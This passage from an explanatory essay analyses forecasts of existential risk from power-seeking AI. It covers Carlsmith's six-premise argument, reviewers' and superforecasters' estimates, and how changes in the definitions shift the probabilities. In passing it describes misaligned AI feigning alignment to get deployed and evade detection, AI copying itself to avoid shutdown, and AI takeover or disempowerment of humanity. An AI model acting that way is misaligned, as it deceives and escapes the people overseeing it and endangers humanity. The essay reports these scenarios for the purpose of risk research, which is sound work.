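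In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. Earlier dates for APS systems can't explain all of this, since even certainty about the first premise would bring the total only to about 8 per cent. A higher probability for the fifth premise may explain part of the rise. In a reply to a review by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith said he had been thinking about revising that premise, because the worlds in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may largely be the worlds in which it takes over. If he had changed only that probability, it would have had to rise from 40 to about 78 per cent to bring the total to 10 per cent.

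Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he described himself as substantially more worried about existential risk from misalignment than the median person there, but this comparison is not a new probability estimate.

### Where the six probabilities come from

For the second premise, Carlsmith expects planning and strategic awareness to be necessary or very helpful for many things people want AI to do. They might also arise because available training methods push towards them, or as a by-product of greater sophistication. The 20 per cent chance he gives to the premise being false covers worlds in which specialised systems do nearly all the useful work without together forming an APS system. He uses "incentives" in a broad sense. If people want tables and can only build flammable ones, there are incentives to build flammable tables,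 even though customers would prefer fire-resistant ones.

This premise is easy to misquote. In a comment on *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that the estimate included only an 80 per cent chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. Another commenter objected that people might try without strong incentives, and that "APS system" is a much more specific term than "agentic AI". Yudkowsky accepted the correction. The commenters then disagreed about the premise itself. One thought it was already true on any reasonable reading, such as one that requires spending of more than a billion dollars a year towards the goal. The other put it at 90 or perhaps 95 per cent, because a system that narrowly missed the APS definition might be more attractive by the time APS systems became possible. Carlsmith explains "incentives" but does not say how large they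 must be to count as strong.

The third premise depends on the word "practically". Carlsmith expects full PS-alignment to be very difficult in a useful APS system, at least with methods like today's, but he is much less sure that practical PS-alignment will be. Developers could limit a system's abilities and control its surroundings, and training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. If the premise were about full PS-alignment instead, his probability would presumably be well above 40 per cent. But the fourth probability would then have to fall, since many systems that aren't fully PS-aligned would never encounter a situation that triggers their power-seeking.

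The premise also requires that aligned systems be much harder to build than misaligned ones that somebody would still want to deploy. If ordinary testing exposed most misaligned systems, and companies feared lawsuits or a public backlash, few of those systems would be attractive to deploy. A misaligned system could still be deployed if it pretended to be aligned, but it would have to care about being deployed and avoid detection by people looking for this behaviour. Carlsmith doesn't know how common such deception would be.

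Carlsmith is more pessimistic about the fourth premise because the earlier ones already describe a world full of misaligned systems that are tempting to use. The least cautious developers would use them, and others would feel pressure to keep up. But he also expects smaller accidents to give warning, and nobody wants to be responsible for a trillion-dollar mistake. He admits that he hasn't thought much about the sixth premise.

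To test how sensitive the result is, Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises and got totals from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. The range is this wide because multiplying six probabilities magnifies changes in them. If each is 46 per cent, the total is about 1 per cent, and if each is 86 per cent, it is about 40 per cent. His central estimate also moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. More broadly, he doubts the estimate because specific visions of the future tend to be wrong and because the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for worrying about it.

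An appendix gives a version with three premises. APS systems become possible (65 per cent), aligned ones are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones (35 per cent), and the misaligned ones disempower people on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe (20 per cent). The product is

65% × 35% × 20% ≈ 4.6%.

The 35 per cent is lower than the corresponding 40 per cent in the long version because the short one no longer assumes strong incentives. Without them, Carlsmith thinks, fewer misaligned systems would look attractive to deploy. His figures imply how much difference this makes. If x is the probability of the alignment premise in a world without strong incentives, then

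80% × 40% + 20% × x = 35%,

so x is 15 per cent.

The two versions are slightly inconsistent. Any catastrophe that meets all six premises also meets the three, so the short version should never give the lower total, but it gives 4.6% and the six-premise version gives 5.1%. Half a percentage point is tiny compared with how much his own estimates vary, and Carlsmith says that small differences are noise. Still, he had tried to keep his probabilities consistent, and a reader who changes a definition has to do the same.

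### Changing a definition without changing the forecast

Carlsmith invites readers who prefer a different milestone of AI progress to use it in place of APS systems. This usually requires changing more than the first number. Let C be the event that somebody builds a system in the chosen class by 2070, and let E be the target event. Then

P(E) = P(C) · P(E | C) + P(not C) · P(E | not C).

The first product covers worlds that contain a system in the class, and the second covers worlds that don't. As with Anna and Ben, a wider class raises P(C) and should lower P(E | C) if the worlds it adds are safer than those already included. The equation is true for every choice of C, so if the definition of E doesn't mention the class, changing the class can't change P(E).

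Suppose a forecaster sorts the possible worlds of 2070 into three groups and estimates the chance of an AI takeover in each.

| World in 2070 | Probability | Chance of takeover in such a world | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every job better and more cheaply than people | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| APS systems exist, but nothing that strong | 40% | 2.5% | 1% |
| No APS systems exist | 20% | 0% | 0% |

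If her class contains only machines that can do every job, then P(C) is 40 per cent and P(E | C) is 20 per cent. The other 60 per cent of worlds contribute 1 percentage point, so P(E | not C) is about 1.7 per cent, and

40% × 20% + 60% × 1.7% ≈ 9%.

If she widens the class to all APS systems, P(C) rises to 80 per cent and P(E | C) falls to 9/80, or 11.25 per cent:

80% × 11.25% + 20% × 0% = 9%.

Her estimate of the probability of a takeover if someone builds dangerous AI has nearly halved, but her overall forecast of a takeover is the same.

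The total does change if E means a takeover by members of the class. If the stronger machines carry out every takeover in the worlds where they exist, the forecast is 8 per cent for the narrow class and 9 per cent for the wide one. Carlsmith's premises are about what APS systems do, so a wider class would normally raise his figure.

Changing P(C) without adjusting the other probabilities is a mistake. If the forecaster in the example widened the class but forgot to adjust the chance of a takeover, she would get 80% × 20%, or 16 per cent. The opposite error, narrowing the class without raising that chance, is easy to make with Carlsmith's numbers, whose last five probabilities multiply to 7.9 per cent. A reader who prefers to think about AI that can do every job might give it a 30 per cent chance by 2070 and multiply by 7.9 per cent to get 2.4 per cent. This is right only if such AI is no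 more dangerous than the average APS system. If she believes that nearly all of Carlsmith's 5.1 per cent comes from worlds with such AI, she should replace the 7.9 per cent with 5.1/30, or 17 per cent, and her total will still be about 5 per cent.

The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, provided an example of this when it held a competition for arguments about AI. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead gave a 15 per cent chance that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential through loss of control of AGI, if someone developed AGI by 2070. He defined AGI as AI that can fully substitute for human labour, so that for any job a person can do, some computer program could do the same job for 25 dollars an hour or less. He also counted AI that transformed the world as profoundly as this would.

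Beckstead's 15 per cent assumes that AGI arrives, so it can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 per cent. Beckstead also gave a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2043 and 60 per cent by 2100. A straight line between these points gives about 39 per cent by 2070, and multiplying that by 15 per cent gives about 6 per cent. Beckstead called Carlsmith's estimates of the individual probabilities pretty reasonable and the final figure "perhaps somewhat low", which fits 6 per cent much better than 15.

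The same is true of thresholds in the middle of the argument. Soares remarked that a trillion dollars isn't all that much these days and offered to use ten trillion. Fewer failures would reach ten trillion, so the fourth probability might fall from 65 to 40 per cent. But those that did would be more likely to end in disempowerment. If every disempowerment involved at least ten trillion dollars of damage, the product of the fourth and fifth probabilities would stay at 26 per cent, so the fifth would have to rise from 40 to 65 per cent.

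### The reviewers' estimates

Open Philanthropy asked reviewers for their own rough probabilities, and described the premises in its questionnaire as "imprecisely operationalized claims". The table below shows twelve sets of answers alongside Carlsmith's. They come from Soares, the reviewers already mentioned, Daniel Kokotajlo (who later led the AI Futures Project), the philosophers Ben Levinstein and David Wallace, the AI researcher Neel Nanda and two anonymous reviewers. The last column divides each overall estimate by the probability of the first premise, to show roughly how likely each person thought a catastrophe would be if APS systems became possible.

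| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall | Overall ÷ premise 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | over 77% | over 90% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% | 84% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 46% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% | 16% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 14% |
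| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 8% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 6% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 2% | 20% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | none | over 80% | far below 1% | below 0.1% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
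| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% |

Soares based his overall figure on the three-premise version, whose premises he gave probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent. The six figures in his row are quick guesses he added later, and they multiply to about 69 per cent.

The highest overall estimate is almost four million times the lowest. Differences in how reviewers read the terms should show most clearly in the first premise, which depends most directly on what counts as an APS system. Answers to it run from 10 per cent to over 99 per cent, though the reviewer who gave the top figure may have meant 0.99 per cent. A tenfold range on this premise can't explain the spread in the overall estimates. Soares and Thorstad, at opposite ends of the table, gave it similar probabilities of 85 and 75 per cent.

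Wallace's overall estimate is a sixth of Levinstein's, but Wallace was slightly more worried about what would happen once APS systems became possible. He expected them later than Levinstein did, and suspected that nobody would learn to build them without also learning a lot about how AI goals work.

Thorstad's figure is so low mainly because of the third and fifth premises. He gave the third 0.1 per cent, four hundred times less than Carlsmith, and the fifth 0.5 per cent, eighty times less. Some of the difference could come from wording, since people could easily disagree about what counts as "much harder". But he also doubted instrumental convergence and was sceptical that any disempowerment would be permanent, and a more exact definition of APS systems wouldn't have removed either doubt.

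Soares said that he was using his own concept instead of Carlsmith's. His concept was AI that can carry out chains of thought long and deep enough to reach what he called "the Scary Stuff", such as designing nanomachines that could kill everyone. He cared less about strategic awareness and considered agentic planning a much weaker condition than Carlsmith did. He acknowledged that some of their apparent disagreement might come from this difference in concepts.

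Differences in definition probably explain little of the gap between Carlsmith's 5 per cent and Soares's 77 per cent. If Soares simply had a more dangerous class of systems in mind, he should have given a higher probability of catastrophe but a lower probability that anyone would build such a system by 2070, and the reverse if he had a less dangerous class in mind. But both of his figures are higher than Carlsmith's.

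Soares expects AI to become dangerous quite suddenly, because better thinking can achieve things that no amount of worse thinking can. For example, he could do a lot with 100,000 hours from trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours from six-year-olds. He therefore thinks few systems will be strong enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to kill everyone. He also expects people to waste any warning they get, and points out that even Covid-19 didn't lead to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous.

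Carlsmith found the comparison with Covid-19 fairly compelling, but he could readily imagine research bans and intense international cooperation if an AI crashed the financial system, killed 50 million people with a biological weapon and was stopped only by turning off the internet. Soares agreed that such a disaster might change people's minds but thought it unlikely, because an AI would need just the right level of ability to cause it.

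Comparing the answers one premise at a time can exaggerate the disagreement. The first anonymous reviewer gave 10 per cent to trillion-dollar failures and 90 per cent to disempowerment if they happened, while Aschenbrenner gave 65 and 20 per cent. Multiplying each pair gives 9 and 13 per cent, so the two reviewers nearly agree about the two steps together. Both were optimistic that people would correct problems in time, but the anonymous reviewer expected this to happen before the damage reached a trillion dollars and Aschenbrenner expected it afterwards. Nanda suggested making warning shots a separate premise, which would have made this kind of optimism easier to see.

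### The multiple-stage objection

Soares also objected to the method, because someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain will tend to give each step a probability near 50 per cent. Multiplying n such steps gives about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the argument is about, so three steps give 12.5 per cent and six give about 1.6 per cent. Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of steps. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Soares gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who broke Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into stages and arrived at a probability that was far too low.

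Multiplying the probabilities is perfectly valid if each one takes full account of the steps before it, but people find this hard to do. Suppose there are three steps, and a forecaster thinks it equally likely that AI alignment is hard or easy. If it is hard, each step has a 90 per cent chance of going wrong. If it is easy, each has a 10 per cent chance. Considered alone, every step has a 50 per cent chance of going wrong, and multiplying gives 12.5 per cent. The correct answer is

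50% × 0.9³ + 50% × 0.1³ ≈ 36.5%.

If the first step goes wrong, alignment is probably hard, so the chance that the second also goes wrong is 82 per cent. After two failures, the chance of a third is 89 per cent. The proper calculation is 50% × 82% × 89%, which gives the same 36.5 per cent. Soares says that probabilities late in an argument should often be this extreme, and that cautious people are reluctant to write them down.

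Carlsmith knew about the problem and included the three-premise version partly to counter it. He also rephrased the premises as statements that things will go well, which gave about a 95 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares thought the rephrasing did nothing to meet his objection, because humanity now survives if any one of the statements is true, so moderate uncertainty about each still produces a high chance of survival. He suggested an argument in which survival requires three things at once: at least 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem, and competent researchers who take alignment seriously. Probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, which he did not offer as his own estimates, would give only a 22.5 per cent chance of survival.

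Carlsmith replied to Soares that this argument depends on whether survival requires all three. Some chance of survival surely remains if one is missing. If that chance were 50%, for example, the total chance of survival would be 22.5% + 77.5% × 50%, or about 61%.

Carlsmith thinks that some claims require many things to happen, so their probabilities should be multiplied. An example is the prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be hit by lightning while a shark eats you. Combining steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith looks for a way of dividing an argument that shows how many separate things it needs and any links between them. He thinks that three premises are close to the minimum, and he sees no obvious reason why the difficulty of alignment should depend much on when APS systems arrive.

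Soares tried the estimate with three premises and with six, and got 77 per cent and 69 per cent. The difference of 8 percentage points supports his objection, but it is small beside the gap of about 70 points between him and Carlsmith. He was also watching out for the effect, so it might be larger for other people. Kokotajlo, who shared the worry, gave six answers that multiply to 44 per cent but put his overall estimate at 65 per cent. Carlsmith's short version gave much the same answer as his long one, but this is weak evidence because he had grown used to thinking in terms of six premises and then tried to make the two agree.

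Lifland made a related objection in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He thinks that people should reason about AI as they do about strategy board games, where a player looks for positions from which she can feel confident of winning. For AI, such a position would be a stable world in which nobody is going to deploy a system that disempowers humanity. Asking how a catastrophe might happen encourages readers to imagine one system, or one group of systems, and forget how many developers there may be. Suppose there are twenty developers, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of deploying a disastrous system. Each one looks fairly safe, but the chance that at least one does it is

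1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Carlsmith answered that forecasting how likely we are to reach a good future is too broad for his purposes, because it would involve human misuse of AI, risks unrelated to AI, and mediocre futures. He accepted that a world in which no one deploys such systems is important and that he might have emphasised it more. Lifland replied that even someone interested only in obvious catastrophes needs to know which situations would be stable enough to prevent them. This is a fair point about the fourth premise in particular, which is true even if only some of the deployed systems go wrong.

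Lifland's own estimate was 30 per cent, and he thought it would be about 35 to 40 per cent if the question covered any existential catastrophe that AI helped to bring about. Broadening the question therefore added 5 to 10 percentage points to his estimate, far less than the 25 points that separated him from Carlsmith on the original question.

### The superforecasters' estimates

A much larger test of the six premises came from Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, people it selects for a strong record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range questions. The Future Fund started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding when FTX collapsed. Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of whom the project listed as AI experts, first reviewed Carlsmith's argument separately. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where they could challenge one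 another and revise their answers. Other superforecasters also added forecasts there. The final figures are the medians of everyone's latest answers in May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters working alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
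| 4. Trillion-dollar failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six figures | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall answer | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters' overall answer in May 2023 was 1 per cent, although their medians for the premises multiply to about 0.2 per cent. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the median of several products can differ from the product of the medians. Suppose three forecasters consider an argument with two steps. One gives the steps 90 and 10 per cent, another gives them 10 and 90, and the third gives them 20 and 20. Their products are 9, 9 and 4 per cent, so the median product is 9 per cent. But the median for each step is 20 per cent, and those two medians multiply to 4 per cent. The difference can also go the other way, as it did when the superforecasters worked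 alone and their median overall answer was lower than the product of their medians.

Some forecasters also gave an overall probability much higher than the product of their six premises. One of the AI experts gave premises that multiply to about 0.4 per cent, but put the overall risk at 15 per cent. Another gave premises that multiply to less than 0.01 per cent, but put the overall risk at 5 per cent. They may have distrusted the multiplication. The survey raised the multiple-stage objection and asked forecasters whether their direct estimates differed from their products. They may also have included catastrophes that didn't fit all six premises. If so, the 1 per cent describes a somewhat broader event than the 0.2 per cent.

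One expert answered every question twice, once for each of two meanings of "strategic awareness". Carlsmith averaged the two sets of answers because counting both was distorting the medians. This was sensible, but the averaged answers aren't forecasts for either of the two classes of system those meanings define.

The superforecasters' May 2023 medians imply about a 10 per cent chance that power-seeking AI will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, close to Carlsmith's 13.5 per cent. They imply about a 0.5 per cent chance of disempowerment, compared with his 5.4 per cent. The main difference is therefore over whether people would recover from a very expensive failure. If Carlsmith had kept his other figures but used the superforecasters' 5 per cent for the fifth premise, his total would have been about 0.6 per cent, which is lower than their own overall answer.

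The sixth premise affects the total less, but more of the disagreement about it may be over definitions. The superforecasters thought permanent disempowerment was more likely than not to fall short of an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers this largely a question of ethics and sees less reason to defer to people whose skill is predicting events. Replacing their median of 40 per cent with his 95 per cent would raise the product of their medians only from 0.2 to 0.5 per cent.

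Carlsmith lowered his confidence slightly in response to the project. He reasoned that, since higher estimates from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower ones should make him less so. He didn't lower it further because the written arguments hadn't persuaded him and he wasn't sure how far a good record on shorter-term questions carries over to 2070.

### The superforecasters on AGI

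Good Judgment also asked about AGI, using the Future Fund's definition. The May 2023 medians were 12 per cent for AGI by 2043, 40 per cent by 2070 and 60 per cent by 2100. The 2070 figure is half the one for APS systems by the same date. The threshold for AGI is much higher, and the AGI question is about whether such systems will exist, while the APS premise is about whether people could build APS systems. If every world with AGI also has APS systems, the medians suggest that half the worlds in which APS systems are possible by 2070 won't have AGI by then.

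Carlsmith notes that the two answers are technically compatible, but it is debatable whether the definitions differ enough to justify so large a gap. Forecasts can also differ when the definitions are nearly the same. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in a separate tournament gave only a 13 per cent chance of AGI by 2070, under a definition with almost the same wording.

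Good Judgment's superforecasters also gave a 6 per cent chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, loss of control over it will cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Next to their 1 per cent for Carlsmith's argument, this looks like a sixfold contradiction. But the 6 per cent assumes AGI, so the comparable figure is

40% × 6% = 2.4%.

The dates may explain much of the remaining difference. If someone builds AGI in 2069, a catastrophe must happen within one year to meet Carlsmith's deadline, while the AGI question allows 131 years, until the end of 2200. The AGI question also mentions only loss of control, without requiring strong incentives or a trillion dollars of damage along the way. The difference in system class should have the opposite effect, because the AGI question leaves out worlds where weaker APS systems cause the catastrophe and AGI doesn't arrive by 2070.

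These figures are compatible. If the superforecasters' 1 per cent falls entirely in worlds that have AGI by 2070, the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 in those worlds is 1/40, or 2.5 per cent. The other 3.5 percentage points of the 6 can plausibly come from the next 130 years and the looser wording.

Limiting the definition to loss of control affects the forecast too. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in a later Open Philanthropy contest, also estimates a risk of about 6 per cent from loss of control if someone develops AGI by 2070. Its estimate for all AGI-related existential catastrophes is about 12 per cent, because that figure includes other routes, such as AI making existing dangers worse. Dropping the loss-of-control condition would therefore double the forecast without changing what anyone expects to happen.

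## Surveys and tournaments that ask about different events

The Good Judgment superforecasters answered Carlsmith's questions, so readers can compare their figures directly with his. Most other forecasters of AI risk have answered different questions. Some estimated how likely AI was to kill a certain share of humanity, and others how likely it was to take over. The deadlines in these questions range from one year to a thousand.

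Lists of forecasts often compare one group's answer to one question with another group's answer to a different question, so readers can't tell whether the answers differ because of the questions or because the groups disagree about the world. The difference probably comes from the questions if the same people answered both, and from disagreement about the world if different people answered the same question, although they may also have interpreted the words differently.

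### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were superforecasters, and most of the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or other threats to humanity, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The institute, which ran the tournament, paid bonuses for accurate forecasts and for explanations that helped others forecast better.

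Hadshar summarised the results on AI in a post written with the institute. One question was whether AI would kill more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and another was whether it would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". Neither question mentions power-seeking or a particular class of AI system. The table gives the median answers of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

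| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. But the choice of event matters almost as much as the choice of group. The superforecasters' estimate for mass death is between five and six times their estimate for extinction, and the experts' is four times theirs. Comparing the experts' estimate for extinction (3 per cent) with the superforecasters' estimate for mass death (2.13 per cent) would make the two groups appear to agree.

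Some of the forecasters' arguments apply to only one of these events. Several teams doubted that AI would cause extinction because many people live in remote places. One pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara. Another thought an AI at war with humanity would have no more reason to hunt down isolated tribes than to exterminate raccoons. These are good arguments against extinction but weak ones against mass death, since most people live in places that are much easier to reach. They are not arguments against a takeover, because an AI could rule the world without reaching people in remote places. A takeover that killed nobody would not count as extinction or mass death.

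Because the institute couldn't reward people in 2022 for being right about 2100, it rewarded them on the longer-range questions for predicting other participants' forecasts. The fifth of participants who were best at this were less worried than the rest. The 16 superforecasters in that group gave a median of 0.088 per cent for extinction by 2100, and the five AI experts gave 0.24 per cent. If people who are good at predicting others' forecasts also tend to be good at predicting the future, this is a reason to trust the lower figures. But the superforecasters did better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known, and five experts is a very small sample.

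There is also some evidence that the superforecasters underestimated progress in AI. According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, they gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached that standard in 2025. This weakens their forecasts of extinction to the extent that those forecasts relied on slow progress in AI. It is much weaker evidence about whether a very capable AI would kill people.

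*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views. Both groups considered the same questions throughout, so much of the gap between them is probably real disagreement.

### How Carlsmith's 14 per cent came to stand beside mass death

Hadshar's summary compares the tournament's results with earlier forecasts. It lists the superforecasters' 2.13 per cent for the death of over a tenth of humanity beside a figure of about 14 per cent by 2070 from Carlsmith. Carlsmith's report contains no estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity. According to a footnote, the 14 per cent comes from multiplying the probabilities he gives his first four premises, so it is his 13.5 per cent chance, rounded up, that power-seeking by APS systems will do more than a trillion dollars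 of damage. AI systems could do that much damage by stealing money or crashing markets, without killing anyone. AI could also kill a tenth of humanity without meeting Carlsmith's premises, for instance if terrorists used it to design a virus. Neither event includes the other, so a consistent forecaster could consider either one much more likely than the other.

The Good Judgment study helps to show how much this matters. In September 2022, while the tournament was still going on, its superforecasters gave medians for the same four premises that multiply to about 8.6 per cent. The apparent gap between Carlsmith and the tournament's superforecasters is a factor of 13.5/2.13, or about 6.3. It can be split into two parts:

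13.5/2.13 = (13.5/8.6) × (8.6/2.13) ≈ 1.6 × 4.

Most of the apparent disagreement seems to come from asking about different events. The factor of 1.6 compares Carlsmith's estimate with that of superforecasters for the same event, while the factor of 4 compares superforecasters' estimates for trillion-dollar damage and mass death. This is only a rough guide, because the two panels had different members and deadlines, and multiplying medians doesn't produce any one person's forecast.

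The extinction figures also refer to different events. The summary lists the question about fewer than 5,000 survivors alongside Carlsmith's 5 per cent and Ord's 10 per cent, which are both for existential catastrophe and so include futures in which billions of people survive. It also lists 1.9 per cent from the forecasting website Metaculus, for an AI failure that kills more than 95 per cent of humanity, which could leave almost 400 million of the world's eight billion people alive. Hadshar explains these differences in footnotes, so a reader who copies only the numbers will miss them.

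Metaculus's figure for the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity by 2100 matches the tournament's question much more closely. It was 3.99 per cent, less than twice the superforecasters' median.

### Forecasts that assume AGI

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. It defined AGI much as the Future Fund did, by whether cheap AI could fully replace human labour. Under this assumption, the median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.225 per cent to 1 per cent among the 78 superforecasters who answered, and from 2 per cent to 6 per cent among the AI experts. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3 per cent for the superforecasters and 7 per cent for the experts.

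Hadshar concludes that assuming AGI more than quadruples the superforecasters' estimate. However, the new question, as she quotes it, asked for the probability of "human extinction" without mentioning the cause. In the main tournament, the median forecast for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1 per cent among superforecasters and 6 per cent among experts, counting those in every field. These match the forecasts that assumed AGI. If people took the new question literally, AGI may have made little difference to their forecasts. Many of them probably assumed that it was about AI, since the previous sentence was about AGI, but we can't tell how many from the answers alone.

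The institute also asked the question about transformative AI, which it defined as AI in a world where total output in one year is more than 15 per cent above the highest output of any earlier year. The superforecasters' medians stayed the same. The experts' median for 2100 fell from 6 to 3 per cent, perhaps because they thought such growth could happen without machines that replace everyone. But only 23 experts answered, so two or three of them could have moved the median.

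### Twenty points apart by 2100, ten over a thousand years

In April and May 2023, the institute tried to find out why people disagreed so much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to locate their disagreement. The researchers recruited 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking to each other. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

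The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", starting before 2100, in which for at least a million years either

- the world economy produces less than a trillion dollars a year, in 2022 dollars, or
- fewer than a million people are alive.

This definition is much narrower than Ord's. It would exclude a permanent takeover by AI systems that kept eight billion people alive and ran a large economy, even though humanity might have lost nearly all its potential.

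The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent during the project, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

The gap probably doesn't come from a misunderstanding, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well and both used an unusually exact definition. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88 per cent. They disagreed about what would happen after that. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone would be difficult even for an advanced AI. The concerned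 group pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how far apart experts and superforecasters usually are.

The groups came much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. It covered several outcomes:

- AI causes human extinction, whether deliberately, by accident or through misuse.
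- Misaligned AI causes the human population to fall by half.
- Misaligned AI, accidents or misuse reduce average human well-being below 4 out of 10.

The concerned group gave a median of 40 per cent for at least one of these, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent. The concerned group's figure was about 170 times the sceptics' on the narrow question, but only a third higher on the broad one.

It would be easy to conclude that the groups mainly disagree about timing, but the event changed along with the deadline. To separate the two effects, one would need to compare the groups on the narrow event over a thousand years, or on the broad one by 2100. A rough calculation suggests that the deadline can't explain everything. Suppose the sceptics thought the broad set of harms was equally likely to begin in any year, provided it hadn't begun already. A 30 per cent chance over 1,000 years would then give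 a chance over the 77 years to 2100 of

1 − 0.7^(77/1000) ≈ 2.7%.

Their median for the narrow event was 0.12 per cent, more than 20 times lower. The rest of the difference must come from the narrower definition, or from an expectation that the yearly risk will be lower this century than in later ones.

Participants' answers to another question give direct evidence that timing matters. They gave the year in which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future, with AI at least as dominant over people as people were over other species in 2023. The median was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. This question counts good outcomes as well as bad ones. Someone who expects AI to overtake humanity in the twenty-fifth century could be very worried about it and still give a tiny probability of disaster by 2100.

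The tournament provides a cleaner test because it kept each event the same and changed only the deadline. For extinction by 2030, the AI experts' median forecast was 200 times the superforecasters'. For 2050 it was about 37 times, and for 2100 about eight times. The relative gap between the groups therefore shrank with longer deadlines, but the absolute gap grew, from about 0.02 percentage points for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100.

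The participants in the adversarial collaboration also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers might narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. But learning the answer would, on average, have reduced the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the definition of "AI takeover" it used elsewhere in the project may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

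### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, has come closest to an experiment on how the event is worded. Its 2023 survey of researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals randomly gave each person one of three versions of a question about extinction.

| What the researcher estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
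| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. A newspaper could use the same data to report accurately either that the average researcher sees a 16 per cent risk or that the typical researcher sees a 5 per cent risk.

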